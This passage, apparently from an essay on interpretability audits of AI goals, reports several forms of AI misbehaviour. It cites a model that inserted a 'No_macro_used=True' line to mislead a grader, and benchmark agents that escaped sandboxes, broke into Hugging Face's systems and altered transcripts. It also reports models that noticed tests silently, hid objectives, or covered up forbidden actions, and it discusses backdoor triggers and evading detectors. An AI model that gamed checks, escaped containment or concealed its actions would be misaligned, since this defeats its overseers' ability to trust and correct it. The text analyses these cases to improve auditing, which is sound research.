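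As part of the audit, the researchers also looked for cases where the model recognized a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens and checked whether any referred to an evaluation. This procedure flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which they took as a rough noise level. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The measure rose when they steered the model toward awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

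This method can also miss a lot. On a test involving blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Sampling explains part of this. If a thought is visible at 10 of a response's 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. But the descriptions did not mention a test even right next to the model's written remarks.

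In a later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers found something closer to a bad motive. The model was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". It gave no reason in its written output, but the descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

Evidence about one motive can also make a model look better. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering the model against awareness of being tested brought back misbehavior that ordinary tests had missed. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the steered model still did no worse than its predecessor, which had misbehaved about 11% of the time. Anthropic's researchers concluded that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they did not think it had been scheming.

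Developers can't always look inside the models they most need to understand. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to Henry, they relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

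### Why planted goals may be easier to find

Auditing games are useful because the researchers know which goal they planted and can score the auditors' answers. But the way they plant the goal may make it unusually easy to find. Marks and colleagues' model was trained on documents that named its objective and explained it in plain English. The model therefore already had a concept that the verbalizer could put into words, and anyone who searched the training data could find the documents. A goal that emerged gradually from millions of rewarded actions would have no such documents describing it.

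Planted goals also usually come from brief, narrow training late in a model's development. Such training leaves conspicuous traces, and auditors may be able to compare the model with an earlier version that lacks the goal. If a goal developed alongside the model's general abilities, there might be no such version. Participants in an auditing game also have reason to think there is something to find, so they will keep looking after an ordinary auditor would have stopped.

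"A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", by DeepMind's team, praises Marks and colleagues' game because it directly tests whether people can understand what happens inside a model. But the paper also warns that models built for experiments are so artificial that researchers can end up studying quirks that won't generalize.

The games may be harder than real audits in one respect, because Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective, and a model that acquired a goal by accident might not conceal it. Researchers have also found causes that nobody planted, including faulty translations in Opus 4.6's training data and Mythos Preview's attempt to mislead a grader. However, several of these investigations started from behavior that already looked strange. Explaining such behavior is easier than finding a goal that has not yet affected anything an auditor has seen.

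To measure how often audits miss natural goals, researchers would need a set of models that were later found to have such goals. Some could come from real incidents. After an incident, researchers could run the standard audit on the model as it was beforehand and see whether the audit would have flagged it. This works only if the developer keeps the model available, which is one reason it matters that METR couldn't query the one at OpenAI.

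### An argument for certification, and its weak points

Someone who thinks interpretability could certify a model's goals has to defend something like the following argument:

1. A goal of the kind in question has an identifiable form inside the network.
2. The units that researchers use can capture that form.
3. The explanation built from those units covers every relevant input.
4. Nothing relevant to the goal lies in the part of the network left unexplained.
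5. Whatever researchers establish before deployment remains true afterward.

If all of this holds, and researchers find no such goal, then the model doesn't have one.

A goal has no identifiable form if it is only a disposition spread over many habits. One could reply that the most dangerous goals are unlikely to be so diffuse, because a model that conceals an aim throughout a long task has to keep track of what it is concealing and from whom. Henry argues that a model must represent a concept before it can act on it or avoid it.

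That is a good reason to expect there will be something to find, but certification requires more. Any capable model represents deception, graders and oversight, because it needs those concepts to follow a novel or recognize a fraud. An auditor would therefore have to show that the model never combines them into an intention to deceive, which means identifying attitudes as well as concepts. In the rigged calculator case, researchers inferred the model's attitude partly from the token at which references to deception appeared, but nobody has a general rule for making such inferences.

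Current units also probably don't capture every goal. For example, the dictionary that represented chocolate in recipes didn't represent the purpose behind it. Natural language autoencoders did better, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. Auditors can combine methods, since one may catch what another misses. This makes them more likely to find a bad goal, but it doesn't show that every possible goal would be visible to at least one method.

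The requirement to cover every relevant input shows most clearly why testing alone won't do. Suppose a goal would reveal itself on a share p of inputs, and an auditor examines n random inputs and sees nothing. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, it falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n.

After testing 10,000 inputs and finding no sign of the goal, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it shows up in fewer than about 300 conversations per million. Even this assumes that the tested inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, and a trigger that depends on the date would break that assumption.

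In principle, an explanation can cover inputs that nobody has tried, as compact proofs do for small networks. But nobody has stated exactly what it means for a model to have no bad goals, so it isn't clear what such a proof would have to show.

Sparse dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained, and natural language autoencoders fail to explain 20% to 40% of the variance. The usual measures of an explanation's completeness are averages, which are especially unsuitable for certifying a model's goals because an explanation could score almost perfectly and still omit the one mechanism that matters. If a mechanism acts on one token in a million, omitting it changes the average loss by only a millionth of its effect on that token.

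A developer could try to avoid this problem by deploying the model without its unexplained part, so that nothing could be hidden there. But Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4 suggests that doing this even at a single layer would make the model much less capable, and researchers would still need to understand everything that was left.

The best argument that a finding will last is that a model's weights don't change between updates, so a fact about the weights stays true until the next update, after which developers can repeat the audit. But a model's goals also depend on its context. Long tasks, tools and messages from other agents can give it goals it didn't have during the audit. Developers will therefore want to keep monitoring the model, which takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to use it on every token of a transcript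 longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training a model against a detector can also weaken the detector.

These weaknesses matter much less for the other two tasks. An auditor can find a bad goal without covering every input, and a partial reading of a model's activations can still be evidence. It might also be possible to certify something much narrower, such as that a particular known trigger can't change a particular output, but that wouldn't establish what the model's goals are.

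### What researchers now aim for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the most ambitious public target. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Even this is a target for detection rather than certification, because a method that detects most problems could still miss some.

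Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, disagreed with such hopes in a post from the same year, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In the passages that Henry quotes, Nanda describes interpretability as one of several layers of defense, useful if it provides some signal and doesn't fail in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioral tests miss 30% of deceptive models and an internal detector misses 40%. Both will miss 12% if their failures are independent, but 30% if the detector fails on every deceptive model that passes the tests, in which case it adds nothing.

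Nanda is more pessimistic about guarantees. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, summarizes him as warning that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

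DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy in December 2025 because of similar doubts. It now judges research by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger aim, such as catching a scheming model. The team thinks it wasted much of 2024 improving the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders without learning whether better reconstructions helped with anything. It still thinks the dictionaries these autoencoders learn can help uncover hidden goals. It also acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

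A commenter on the post disagrees with this response, arguing that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Darwin could hardly have said in advance how his theory would be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly argues that if researchers keep only the work that beats simple baselines, they will stop doing the work that produces understanding. It singles out natural language autoencoders as failing by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the thoughts the verbalizer reports may be made up.

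Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points about tracing and invention. But their tool beat the alternatives when agents had no access to the training data, so it still works as a practical aid. The criticism is stronger for certification, because an auditor who relied on a clean report from the verbalizer would have to trust a second language model whose own workings nobody has explained.

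At Anthropic, Lindsey announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026, less than a month before 2027, Amodei's target year. The team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that models don't put into words, and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the team spends more time on forensic investigations.

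These programs mostly aim to find bad goals and gather evidence. Others are still interested in more complete explanations. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata believes, auditors would have better units to analyze, and less of the network would go unexplained. They would still have to work out which combinations of neurons amount to a goal and what those neurons would do on inputs nobody has tried.
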